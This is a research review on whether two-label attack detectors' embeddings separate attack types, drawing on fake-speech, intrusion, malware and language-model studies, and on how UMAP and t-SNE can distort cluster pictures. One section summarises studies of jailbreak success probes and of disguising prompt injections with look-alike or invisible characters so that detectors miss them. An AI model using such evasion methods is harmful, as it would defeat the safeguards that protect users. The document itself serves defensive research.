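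Mehta and Bonner made most of their labels by dividing up the embeddings of an already trained network, so the labels may have carried over some of what that network had learned. But training on eight handmade labels also beat training on the 1,000 classes at matching human similarity judgments. The eight labels combined three distinctions, which were natural or artificial, large or small, and indoor or outdoor. When Mehta and Bonner instead derived labels from raw pixel values, which reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, the trained network matched brain recordings less well than an untrained one. Coarse training can therefore make a representation either more or less informative about other distinctions. The study concerns broad categories and mostly used more than two labels, so it is only indirect evidence about attack types.

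### Hidden subclasses under two labels

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) trained networks on only two labels, which is closer to the detector's situation. Their 2020 method, GEORGE, aims to find hidden groups on which a classifier performs badly. They took the embeddings from the penultimate layer, reduced them with UMAP, and clustered the examples of each label separately. They set the number of clusters automatically, using a procedure based on the silhouette score.

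In one task, the labels were "water-bird" and "land-bird", and 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. The other tasks were to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, blond from non-blond people, and digits below 5 from the rest, with most of the 8s removed. For each hidden subclass, the team looked for the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. The table gives the precision and recall levels that the best cluster exceeded in the stated share of training runs.

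| Hidden subclass | Share of its label | Precision | Recall | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Water-birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Land-birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Benign lesions, no coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Benign lesions needing a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |

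The figures for water-birds on land show how a subclass can be concentrated in a cluster without having one of its own. Among 1,000 water-birds, 50 would be on land. A cluster with a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.19 would contain about 46 of those 50, out of about 240 birds in total. Water-birds on land would be almost four times as common in the cluster as among all water-birds, but most of the cluster would still be other birds. If an attack type had the same figures, an analyst could use the cluster to narrow a search but could not label the whole cluster as that type.

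The clearest separation in the table was between benign skin images with and without a brightly coloured patch, an accident of data collection. About half of the benign images contained a patch, which made them easy to recognise as benign. The images without one often fell into more than one cluster, which explains their recall of 0.59. When the team combined those clusters, precision exceeded 0.99 and recall exceeded 0.97. The network had separated the images by a feature that helped it predict the label but was unrelated to any medical difference between the lesions.

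In the same data, the images without a patch also split further in 70% of runs. At least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with below 7% in every other cluster. The training labels didn't mark which lesions had needed a biopsy, so embeddings trained on two labels can sometimes reveal a distinction that matters to experts.

The network trained on two hair-colour labels did not place blond men in a clear group, although the photos evidently contained enough information to find most of them. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered embeddings from a large image network trained on other data, precision for this subclass rose from 0.14 to 0.93, though recall fell from 0.88 to 0.68. On the other datasets, the original embeddings worked better for the team's overall purpose, so the effect of training on two labels varied by dataset.

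Sohoni and colleagues also explain when a separation has to exist. A classifier's output depends only on the embedding, so two subclasses with the same distribution of embeddings would have the same error rate. If a detector catches 99% of floods but 80% of forged gear readings, the two types must therefore differ somewhat in the embedding. That difference may be small, and the argument doesn't apply if the detector catches almost every attack of both types. Yang and colleagues found that classes can separate even without a gap in accuracy, but this isn't guaranteed.

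### Information that the label does not require

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested what happens to information that does not help with the training task. They made images that each combined an independently chosen shape, texture and colour. They trained networks to recognise one of the three properties, then measured how well linear probes could decode the other two.

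The same probes already worked surprisingly well on untrained networks. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, colour could be decoded perfectly. After training, the property that the network had learned to recognise was easier to decode, unless decoding had already been perfect. Accuracy for the other two properties fell but stayed above chance (14.3% for seven options), so training had weakened the irrelevant information without removing it.

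Training a detector might weaken its information about attack type, just as training a network on shape can weaken its information about colour. A probe on the trained detector could then beat chance but do worse than the same probe on an untrained detector. In that case, decoding the types would show only that training had not erased them.

But attack type differs from colour in this experiment because colour gave no information about shape, whereas any feature that reveals a flood also reveals an attack. Training may therefore strengthen the features that mark particular attack types, since they help the detector detect attacks in general. Details that do not help with detection, such as the car's speed during a flood, are more like the irrelevant colours.

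Another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments is relevant to attacks that share several signs. They trained networks on images in which two properties, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. The networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, matching how easily each could be decoded before training. The less strongly represented property was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In some other tests, an easy but less reliable feature suppressed a harder, more reliable one.

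If every attack on a car disturbed the order of messages in the same easily detected way, a network might rely on that disturbance and weaken the features that distinguish the attacks. The embeddings of very different attacks could then end up close together.

### What this predicts for attacks

Attack types often have little in common besides their label, so "attack" is more like Nguyen and Kornblith's shuffled categories than the natural ones. For example, a flood looks nothing like a forged gear reading, which may pass for an ordinary message. A detector will probably need different features to catch different types, unless they all share one sign that is easy to detect. It would not be surprising, then, if its embeddings separated the types, though the raw features may separate them just as well.

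The prediction is weaker for gear and RPM attacks, which are the most likely of the four types to overlap, as bicycles and motorcycles did. They could still separate if the network uses the message identifiers, because gear and RPM messages have different ones.

The windows could blur the types further, because a window with only one or two forged messages still counts as an attack. Such windows might resemble each other and normal traffic more than they resemble heavier attacks of their own type. One could check this by scoring how well the types separate at different numbers of attack messages per window.

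The closest evidence on attack types absent from training comes from tests on unfamiliar images. Nguyen and Kornblith used their trained networks to cluster four other image collections. Training on fine labels usually gave only slightly purer clusters than training on coarse ones, except for a collection of cat and dog breeds that overlapped heavily with the fine training classes. Coarse labels can therefore produce features that help to group unfamiliar images.

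*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) reports experiments with networks trained on several kinds of images, including cars and birds. Classes absent from training formed better clusters when they resembled the training classes, a trend that held in 29 of 32 experiments. If attacks follow the same pattern, a new variant of a familiar attack would be more likely to form a recognisable group than an attack unlike anything in the training data.

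## What have tests on attack detectors found?

Very few studies test the claim directly, by training a detector on only two labels and scoring how well its embeddings identify attack types. The clearest figures come from three related papers on fake speech. Studies of network intrusion, malware and language models offer less direct evidence, because they used more informative labels or measured something other than attack type.

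### Fake speech

Systems that identify people by voice need to reject computer-generated speech. Detectors usually learn from two labels, genuine and fake. The public dataset ASVspoof 2019 also labels each fake with the speech-synthesis or voice-conversion system that produced it, and researchers treat these systems as attack types.

*An Explainable Probabilistic Attribute Embedding Approach for Spoofed Speech Characterization* (Chhibber, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) compared a detector called AASIST with two variants. RawBoost-AASIST is trained on recordings with artificial noise added, and SSL-AASIST starts from a speech model already trained on other data. The researchers trained decision trees, which apply a series of thresholds to individual numbers in each detector's embeddings, to identify the six attack types in the detectors' training data. On recordings outside the training set,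 the trees were right 91.6% of the time for AASIST, 88.0% for RawBoost-AASIST and 71.9% for SSL-AASIST, compared with about 17% for guessing.

*Towards Explainable Spoofed Speech Attribution and Detection* (Mishra, Chhibber and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 17 attack types. A linear probe on AASIST's embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 90.16%, compared with 5.9% for guessing. This is strong evidence that attack types are decodable, which is the weakest of the four claims.

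AASIST's own training data contained only six of the 17 attack types. Even if the probe classified those six perfectly, it must have averaged about 85% on the other eleven to reach 90.16% overall. The embeddings therefore carried information that distinguished attacks absent from the detector's training data. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples of all 17 types, which an analyst facing a new attack would not have.

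SSL-AASIST had the lowest detection error of the three detectors (0.22%, against 0.83% for AASIST) but the lowest accuracy on attack types. Chhibber and colleagues suggest that its earlier training helped it generalise across attacks, and that AASIST retained traces of specific ones. The two detectors differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show that better detection causes lower accuracy on attack types.

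*Explainability by Design* (2026) found the same pattern with a more flexible classifier. It trained AASIST and SSL-AASIST on two labels, froze them, and trained extra layers to name the 17 types. Balanced accuracy was 81.96% for AASIST and 61.71% for SSL-AASIST, again the better detector. Training the whole network on labels describing the attacks raised both above 99.6%. The audio therefore contains almost everything needed to identify the types, but much of it was hard to recover from the two-label embeddings. Part of the gap may exist because the fully trained networks learned from all 17 types, while the frozen detectors learned from only six.

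Some of the information that can be recovered from the embeddings may also have little to do with how the attacks work. The 2026 team added artificial noise to each recording and trimmed silence from both ends, because silence can give a classifier an accidental clue. With both changes, the score of an earlier method for identifying attacks from AASIST's embeddings fell from 90.23% to 84.37%. The team did not report the effect of each change separately, so the noise could explain the whole drop.

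None of the three papers applied the same probe to the raw audio or to an untrained detector, so they cannot show that training produced the structure. Some evidence suggests that the input already contained it. *Time-Domain Based Embeddings for Spoofed Audio Representation* (2022) reports that features computed with fixed audio filters, without a trained detector, fully separated the attacks in the same dataset's training portion.

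The evidence for clusters is even weaker. Mishra and colleagues show t-SNE plots in which the attack types overlap more for SSL-AASIST than for AASIST, but report no clustering score. In *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026), UMAP plots of a system that both verifies speakers and rejects fakes show no separation by attack type. The paper attributes this to the system reducing its information about fakeness to a single score before the plotted layer. Much other work on tracing fake speech cannot test the claim because it trains the embeddings on attack labels, as *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing* (2025) does.

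### Unknown network attacks

Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, trained a small neural network on normal traffic and three attacks, using 20 features of each connection, such as its duration and number of packets. They compared a version with a separate label for each attack to one that merged the three into a single "malicious" label. The embedding had only two numbers.

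Corsini and Yang then tested whether six existing techniques could flag attacks absent from training as unfamiliar. The most successful, a nearest-neighbour test, measures the distance from a new connection's embedding to its 25th nearest neighbour among training examples of the predicted class. It flags the connection if that distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the test would flag about 5% of familiar traffic.

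They also trained versions with centre loss, a simple form of what they call contrastive learning. For each correctly classified example, it adds a penalty of ½‖h − c‖², where h is the example's embedding and c is a learned centre for its label. This pulls examples with the same label together. The table gives the percentage of unknown attack traffic that the nearest-neighbour test flagged, for three groups of training attacks.

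| Training attacks | Two labels | One label per attack | Two labels, centre loss | One label per attack, centre loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 73.3 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| Second group | 50.2 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 68.8 |
| Third group | 52.6 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 56.7 |

Without centre loss, separate attack labels helped in every group, by 9 to 12 percentage points. Results were less consistent for a technique based on a simplified silhouette. With separate labels, the share of unknown attack traffic it flagged rose from 1.5% to 25.4% after training on the second group and from 13.9% to 17.9% after the third, but fell from 13.1% to 9.5% after the first. Corsini and Yang report that separate labels generally helped across the six techniques. Two-label training therefore seems to make embeddings less useful for spotting new attacks, although they still reveal many.

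With two labels, centre loss made new attacks easier to detect in all three groups, though only slightly in the third. It also pulls all the known attacks towards one centre, which would tend to make their types harder to tell apart, but Corsini and Yang did not measure whether that happened.

The totals also hide large differences between attacks. When the network had separate labels for the first group of attacks, the nearest-neighbour test flagged only 1% of the traffic from one unfamiliar denial-of-service attack. After the network was trained on the second group, the test flagged all of that traffic.

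A detector can flag an attack as unfamiliar without recognising it as a distinct type. Suppose normal traffic lies near (0, 0) in a two-number embedding, known attacks lie near (10, 0), and two new attacks both lie near (5, 8). Both are more than 9 units from anything familiar, so a distance test could flag every example. But if the two attacks are thoroughly mixed, no one could tell from the embeddings that there are two types.

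Flagged traffic may be harmless. When Corsini and Yang applied their techniques to a dataset from another network, the techniques rejected more than 70% of its harmless traffic. The study bears on whether two-label embeddings help to detect new attacks, which is one part of the most ambitious claim, but it does not test whether the embeddings group new attacks by type.

### Windows malware

*Efficient Malware Analysis Using Metric Embeddings*, whose plot showed clusters for many malware families, also tests whether embeddings of Windows programs help with several tasks, including detecting malware and identifying its family. The embeddings were trained on much more than two labels.

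The researchers trained the main embeddings on the output of a tool that lists what each program can do, such as encode data or communicate over a network. For one method, they grouped programs with similar lists into roughly 100,000 clusters and split each cluster into malicious and harmless files. Training then moved the embeddings of programs from the same cluster closer together and pushed others apart. A second method used how similar the lists were, and a third combined the two.

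The researchers then trained new classifiers on 32-number embeddings to recognise 11 broader attributes, such as ransomware and spyware, in another dataset. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen file with the attribute scores higher than one without it. With the cluster-based embeddings, the area ranged from 0.783 for packed files (whose code is compressed or disguised) to 0.982 for flooders. The attributes could therefore be decoded, but the embeddings had been trained on labels far more detailed than the attributes. In a two-label detector, the training labels are less detailed than the attack types to be decoded.

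A second experiment came closer. The researchers first trained a network only to separate malicious from harmless files, then trained it further to group files by a similarity code from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. One version kept the malicious-harmless objective during this second stage. It identified malware families more accurately than a classifier using all 2,381 raw features, at every embedding size from 32 to 256 numbers. The version without that objective in the second stage needed a larger embedding to beat the raw features.

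This suggests that a network trained with a two-label objective can also hold useful information about families, and that the objective may even help. But the file groups could have supplied that information, since files with similar structure often belong to the same family. The researchers did not report how well the network identified families after the first stage, when it had learned from only two labels. Comparing that score with the existing result for raw features would have been a much better test of whether two-label training makes families easier to decode.

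### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 different methods. They ran the prompts through five language models and trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict one of two labels for each attempt, success or failure. The language models themselves had not been trained as attack detectors.

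When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and repeatedly trained on nine and tested on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. Using probes that could draw curved boundaries did not solve this problem. The probes transferred better only for a Mistral model without explicit safety training.

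The team concludes that different methods succeed by exploiting different internal features. If so, jailbreak types may be distinguishable, but the experiment did not try to identify the method or find clusters. A probe can also fail on a new method for a simpler reason, such as a shift in all the activations that leaves its boundary in the wrong place. The study is mainly relevant to the claim about new attacks, because it shows that a binary probe trained on several kinds of attack may not work on another.

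Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model processes. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, trained three detectors on ordinary inputs, two kinds of injection and disguised inputs. Each was at least 99.3% accurate. But Mashaido and Das argue that the embeddings of disguised inputs partly collapse onto those of ordinary ones, because the closest pair in one detector was only 1.02 apart.

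The average distances suggest much less overlap. Ordinary and disguised inputs were 24.34 apart on average, close to the 23.93 to 25.79 between other pairs of classes. The average distance was 1.71 between two ordinary inputs and 3.33 between two disguised ones. The averages and their spread would fit a simple arrangement in which about 4% of the disguised inputs lie among the ordinary ones and the rest form a compact cluster of their own.

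Many of those 4% could be the detector's mistakes. Its overall error rate was 0.7%, and disguised inputs were one of four equally common classes. If all the errors were on disguised inputs, the detector would have misclassified 2.8% of them. Others may have been only lightly disguised, because the procedure that created them applied each alteration at random.

The study does not test whether unlabelled types emerge, because the detectors learned a separate label for each of the four classes. But the disguised class grouped several techniques under one label, including look-alike characters, invisible characters and added punctuation. Mashaido and Das could therefore have tested for unlabelled structure by scoring how well the embeddings separated inputs altered in different ways.

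## How does UMAP turn an embedding into a picture?

UMAP works in two phases. The first links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives every link a weight, and the second arranges the points on a page so that linked points lie close together. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives both phases from topology but also describes them as an ordinary computation on a network of links. The second phase uses the links rather than the original distances, so any distance information the links omit is largely missing from the picture.

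### From distances to links

The user chooses a number, k, and UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of every point. For a detector's embeddings, each point is the list of numbers that represents one traffic window, and nearness usually means straight-line distance. Other distance measures give different pictures. *Basic UMAP Parameters*, a tutorial for McInnes and colleagues' Python package umap-learn, applies UMAP to 800 random colours. The colours fall along a line when distance is based only on redness, and form a circle when it is based on hue. Choosing a measure needs particular care with raw features, because the feature with the largest numbers can dominate a straight-line distance.

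UMAP then turns distances into weights, separately for each point. Its theory assumes that the data lie evenly spread over a curved surface. Real data rarely do, so UMAP gives each point its own scale, on which a close neighbour in a crowded region counts about as much as a distant neighbour in a sparse one. Let ρ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight

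w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ).

UMAP chooses σ for each point so that the point's k weights add up to log₂(k). McInnes and colleagues chose this total through experiments. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1.

Suppose k is 4 and a window's nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Subtracting ρ = 1.0 leaves 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The weights must add up to log₂(4) = 2. With σ = 1 they add up to 2.79, which is too high, and with σ = 0.2 they add up to 1.46, which is too low. The right value of σ is about 0.41, which gives weights of about 1, 0.62, 0.30 and 0.09.

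A link can have a different weight in each direction, because each window has its own ρ and σ. One window may also be missing from the other's list of neighbours, in which case the weight in that direction is 0. UMAP merges the two weights, w₁ and w₂, into

w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂.

If the two weights were the probabilities of independent events, the merged weight would be the probability that at least one of them happens. For example, weights of 0.30 and 0.62 merge into 0.73. Merging never lowers a weight, so even a window very far from all the others keeps a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour.

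### From links to positions

UMAP gives the points starting positions and adjusts them in rounds. According to umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*, the default is 200 rounds for large datasets and 500 for small ones. In each round, UMAP draws each link with a probability equal to its weight, so a link of weight 0.30 is drawn in about three rounds out of ten. For each link drawn, it moves the two linked points closer together, then pushes the first point away from five randomly chosen points. The moves shrink from round to round until the layout settles.

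To decide how strongly to pull or push, UMAP gives each pair of points on the page a similarity, v. In its idealised form, v is 1 up to a chosen minimum distance and exp(−(distance − minimum)) beyond it. The software uses a smooth approximation. McInnes and colleagues state the goal as minimising the following loss, summed over all pairs:

−Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)].

The first term gets smaller as linked points move closer together, and the second gets smaller as points with a weak link or none move apart. Each pair's contribution is smallest when v equals w. A perfect layout would therefore place strongly linked points closer together than weakly linked ones, and a reader could recover the weights from the picture.

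Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) showed in *On UMAP's true loss function* that the random sampling optimises a different loss from the stated one. On average, it applies the pulls at the intended strength but leaves out most of the pushes. When k is 4, the weights of a window's links add up to roughly 2, so UMAP draws about two of its links per round and gives it about ten random pushes. In a dataset of 10,000 windows, it therefore pushes the window away from any particular other window only about once in 1,000 rounds. The stated loss would give that push a weight of 1 − w, which is 1 for all unlinked pairs, but the sampling gives it a weight of about 0.001.

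Damrich and Hamprecht's general formula for this weight is

r = (D₁ + D₂)m / 2n,

where D₁ and D₂ are the total link weights of the two points, m is the number of random pushes per pull, and n is the number of points. The best similarity for a pair is then w / (w + r) instead of w. If r is 0.001, a link of weight 1 has a target of 0.999 and a link of weight 0.09 has a target of 0.989. Unlinked pairs have a target of 0.

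With a minimum distance of 0.1, the idealised formula places two points about 2.5 apart in the plot if their similarity is 0.09, but only 0.11 apart if it is 0.989, almost as close as the nearest neighbours. UMAP cannot match all these distances at once, and it still pulls strongly linked points together more often than weakly linked ones. But the layout depends mostly on which points are neighbours and only slightly on how near they are in the embedding.

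Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on measurements of gene activity in worm cells. The pushes had an average weight of 0.9999 in the stated loss, but sampling never gave them a weight above 0.0043. They then reversed the link weights, so that each cell had its strongest link to the most distant of its listed neighbours. The plot looked much the same, and they thought it was slightly better.

Another test used 1,000 points drawn from a flat ring, with their original positions as the starting layout. The data already had two dimensions, so UMAP could have left the points where they were, but it shrank the ring's width until the band was nearly a line. The sharp, thin shapes common in UMAP plots can therefore come from the strong attraction between neighbours.

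Restoring the missing pushes would not fix this. On the ring data, a layout with all the points infinitely far apart had a lower stated loss than UMAP's plot. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) also reports that using the stated loss produces too much repulsion. UMAP probably makes readable pictures because it does not minimise its stated loss.

### What happens to the original distances

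The table repeats the calculation for the window with four neighbours after two changes to its distances.

| Change | Distances | ρ | σ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 1, 0.62, 0.30, 0.09 |
| Multiply by 0.01 | 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0041 | 1, 0.62, 0.30, 0.09 |
| Add 9 | 10.0, 10.2, 10.5, 11.0 | 10.0 | 0.41 | 1, 0.62, 0.30, 0.09 |

Multiplying the distances by a constant multiplies σ by the same constant, which cancels out in the formula. Adding a constant to the distances adds the same constant to ρ, and the subtraction removes it. If either change applied to every distance in a dataset, all the links would keep their weights, so the change would not itself alter UMAP's picture.

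The second change lowers the silhouette score, even though it leaves the links the same. The window in the earlier silhouette example scored 0.8, with average distances of 0.2 to its own type and 1.0 to the nearest other type. Adding 9 to each distance makes the averages 9.2 and 10.0, and the silhouette drops to 0.8 / 10.0 = 0.08 because the window is now almost as far from its own type as from the nearest other type.

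t-SNE has a similar property, which Bergam and colleagues used in their proof about misleading plots. It ignores a constant added to every squared distance. UMAP does not ignore this change completely, but adding 99 to each squared distance in the example only changes the weights to 1, 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05.

An exact shift of this kind generally needs almost as many dimensions as there are points, so it can't occur in 64-dimensional embeddings of thousands of windows. Random noise spread over very many dimensions has roughly the same effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. In 64 dimensions, noise that strong would vary enough between pairs to change which windows are neighbours. Added distance is therefore a bigger concern for very high-dimensional inputs than for a small detector's embeddings.

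UMAP adjusts scale separately for each point, so for any detector, the plot can hide how close together the embeddings are. Training can shrink all the attack embeddings towards one point while normal traffic stays far away (neural collapse). Suppose the attack embeddings end up 100 times closer together but otherwise keep their arrangement. Each attack window keeps the same attack windows as its nearest neighbours, and the weights of those links do not change, so UMAP can draw the attack types as large and as far apart as it did before the collapse.

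For example, suppose floods and fuzzy attacks form two tight groups 0.02 apart, and both are 2 away from normal traffic. If each group contains many more than k windows, every window's k nearest neighbours are in its own group, so no links join the groups. UMAP then has to place three separate pieces. The software can use the original distances to set their starting positions, but no later step preserves those distances. In the plot, the gap between the two attack types may look as wide as the gap between attacks and normal traffic, although it is 100 times smaller in the embedding.

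This sensitivity can reveal fine structure that a plot drawn to scale would hide. But the gaps between clusters carry little information about distances in the embedding. UMAP also scales each plot separately, so in a pair like the car detector's, a wider gap between gear and RPM attacks in the second plot would not show that the network had moved them apart.

The size of a cluster is just as hard to interpret. Narayan and colleagues, cited by Damrich and Hamprecht, observed that UMAP spreads out dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. A compact cluster may therefore contain windows that differ widely, and a broad one may contain many windows that are almost identical. umap-learn's densMAP option encourages the density around each point in the picture to match the density in the data. This makes cluster sizes more informative, but it is not designed to restore the distances between clusters.

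### Settings that change the picture

The n_neighbors setting controls how many neighbouring points UMAP considers around each point. *Understanding UMAP*, an article from Google's PAIR research group, calls it the most important parameter. With two neighbours, umap-learn's plot of random colours broke up into short chains and isolated points. With 20, the plot gave a fairly good overall view. With 200, a quarter of the data, it kept the broad arrangement but no longer always placed the most similar colours side by side.

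The number-of-neighbours setting can determine whether a rare attack type gets its own cluster. Suppose a dataset contains only 20 RPM windows. The default setting is 15, but the software counts each point as its own first neighbour, so each window links to 14 others. These could all be RPM windows, and the type would then form a separate piece. With a setting of 50, each RPM window links to 49 others, but at most 19 of those can be RPM windows, so at least 30 links lead to other types. Those links may pull the RPM windows into another cluster, unless the other types are so distant that the links have almost no weight.

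The minimum distance, min_dist, controls how tightly points can pack together in the plot. In the tutorial's plot, the points form clumps and strings at 0 and spread out more evenly as the value rises towards 1. McInnes and colleagues regard the parameter as essentially aesthetic because it doesn't affect the links, but it changes how convincing clusters look and any silhouette score computed from the plot.

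A paper that reports using "default settings" should also name the software. The default minimum distance is 0.1 in the Python package umap-learn but 0.01 in the R package uwot, according to uwot's documentation, *Dimensionality Reduction with UMAP*. The version matters too, because umap-learn now offers several methods of optimising the layout.

The starting layout mainly affects where clusters lie relative to one another. By default, umap-learn uses a spectral layout, which uses the network of links to place linked points near each other. The user can instead start from random positions, from the two directions in which the data vary most, or from any chosen coordinates. Later rounds pull only neighbours together, so they do little to correct the arrangement of distant groups. According to Damrich and Hamprecht, Kobak and Linderman attribute UMAP's reputation for showing large-scale structure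 to its starting layout. t-SNE also captured more of that structure when it started from a similarly informative layout.

The random seed affects the details of the plot. UMAP uses chance in its search for neighbours, its choice of links and its random pushes, so two runs on the same data give different coordinates. In umap-learn's *UMAP Reproducibility*, two plots of 70,000 handwritten digits look similar but differ on close inspection. Fixing the seed made two further runs identical but slowed them, because the software could no longer split the layout work between processor cores. In older versions, even fixing the seed may not have given identical results. UMAP's *Releases* lists a change in version 0.5.6 titled "Setting random state could still lead to stochastic results".

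A fixed seed lets others reproduce a plot, but it does not show that other seeds would lead to the same conclusion. The guide quotes Vito Zanotelli, who compares setting a seed to signing a waiver that declares the main conclusions do not depend on chance. Someone who claims one cluster per attack type should therefore look at plots from several seeds before choosing one to publish.

UMAP is fairly stable compared with similar methods. McInnes and colleagues compared plots of a million cell measurements with plots of random samples from them. UMAP's plot of a 5% sample matched its full plot more closely than any of t-SNE's sample plots matched t-SNE's full plot. But they warn that UMAP's approximations can produce poor layouts for datasets of fewer than 500 points, which could affect a plot of only the rarer attacks. A stable plot can also be inaccurate, since UMAP can make the same distortion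 every time.

Clustering UMAP's output can produce different groups under different settings. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied a network that decodes radio signals. They tried reducing its activations with UMAP before applying a density-based clustering algorithm, which usually produced more clusters and left more samples unclustered. A few combinations of settings left almost no samples unclustered, but this improvement did not extend to other layers or variants of the method. They decided to use UMAP only for plots. Clustering without UMAP found no strong groups in the network, and the UMAP plots showed activations varying continuously with the signal-to-noise ratio.

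### Supervised UMAP

UMAP normally uses only the data, and the researcher colours the points by attack type afterwards. It also has a supervised mode, in which the user supplies a label for each point. In this mode, UMAP weakens links between points with different labels, and by default it gives the labels and the data equal weight.

umap-learn's *UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning* demonstrates the effect on 70,000 photos of clothing in ten classes. Without labels, the coats, shirts and pullovers overlapped heavily. With labels, all ten classes separated cleanly, apart from a few stray points. The supervised run also used 15 neighbours instead of 5, but the guide attributes the separation to the labels. In a second example, ordinary UMAP did not separate galaxies by type, while the supervised version separated most of them.

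If a researcher gave UMAP the attack types as labels, the plot could show a cluster for each type even if the network's embeddings mixed them together. Supplying only the labels "attack" and "normal" would be less serious, because it would widen the gap between those two groups without directly separating the attack types. Readers can't distinguish either plot from an ordinary UMAP plot by looking at it, so a paper has to state which labels UMAP received, if any.

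Supervised UMAP can be a fair test if the researcher builds the layout from labelled windows and then adds new windows without their labels. In the clothing example, most of the new photos landed among others of their class, though some T-shirts landed with the shirts and some pullovers with the coats. For attack embeddings, such a result would show that the types are decodable, as a probe does, but not that they form clusters without help from labels.

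## When does UMAP create clusters, and when does it hide them?

Ordinary UMAP receives no attack labels, so it cannot use them to group windows by type, as supervised UMAP can. It can still show wide gaps where the embedding has narrow ones or none, and it can split or hide groups that the embedding keeps together. Researchers have proved more about t-SNE, an older method that also places neighbours close together.

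### Weak clusters that look strong

t-SNE starts by converting each point's distances to the other points into shares that add up to 1. The share for point j is

pⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−dₖ² / 2σ²),

where dⱼ is the distance to point j, σ is a scale that differs from point to point, and the sum covers all the other points. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction, and every term at the bottom, by exp(−C / 2σ²). The factor cancels, so the shares do not change and neither do the layouts that t-SNE can settle on.

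Bergam and colleagues used this cancellation to prove two theorems. The first generalises their result about silhouettes near 0. For any dataset whose points fall into groups, they can construct an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from both datasets at any perplexity (t-SNE's rough equivalent of UMAP's number of neighbours).

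The second theorem shows that almost identical data can produce completely different plots. For example, t-SNE might plot two datasets differently when all their squared distances lie between 0 and 100. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance puts them all between 10,000 and 10,100. The two datasets' squared distances now differ by at most 1%, but each dataset's plot stays the same. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points, where changes of no more than 1% made t-SNE draw strikingly different pictures.

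They also made an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. In the impostor, the distances between cells were nearly equal but all kept their original order, so every cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were hard to tell apart, but a chart of the distances themselves showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

An appendix repeats some of the experiments with UMAP. Its plots of the real cells and the impostor showed much the same clusters, but in different positions, so added distance affects UMAP's plots somewhat, whereas it doesn't affect t-SNE's at all. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. Bergam and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and don't prove any results about UMAP. Similar clusters are to be expected, though, because UMAP's links depend mainly on which points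 are neighbours, and those are the same in the impostor.

Exact impostors need far more dimensions than a 64-number embedding has, but reducing the dimensions before running t-SNE does not entirely remove the problem. Bergam and colleagues took 1,000 points from two overlapping clouds in 100 dimensions, weakened the clusters to different degrees, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The added distance then had some effect on the t-SNE plots, but datasets with very different silhouettes still produced similar plots.

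### Continuous data broken into islands

The impostors had weak clusters, but UMAP can also suggest clusters in data that have none, and repeating the run may not expose the mistake. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) tested how much UMAP's plots of 31 datasets changed between runs at the default settings. For most dataset sizes, they made 100 or 1,000 plots, rotated and scaled them to match, and compared the positions of the points.

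One dataset was a sample from a three-dimensional Gaussian, a single round cloud that is densest in the middle and thins out evenly. The plots showed patches of high and low density that the Gaussian does not have. They were also extremely stable, and the median position of each point over 1,000 runs gave almost the same picture as a single run. In any finite sample, some points happen to fall close together, and a new random seed leaves the sample and almost all of its neighbour links unchanged. UMAP therefore produces the same patches from these chance groupings each time.

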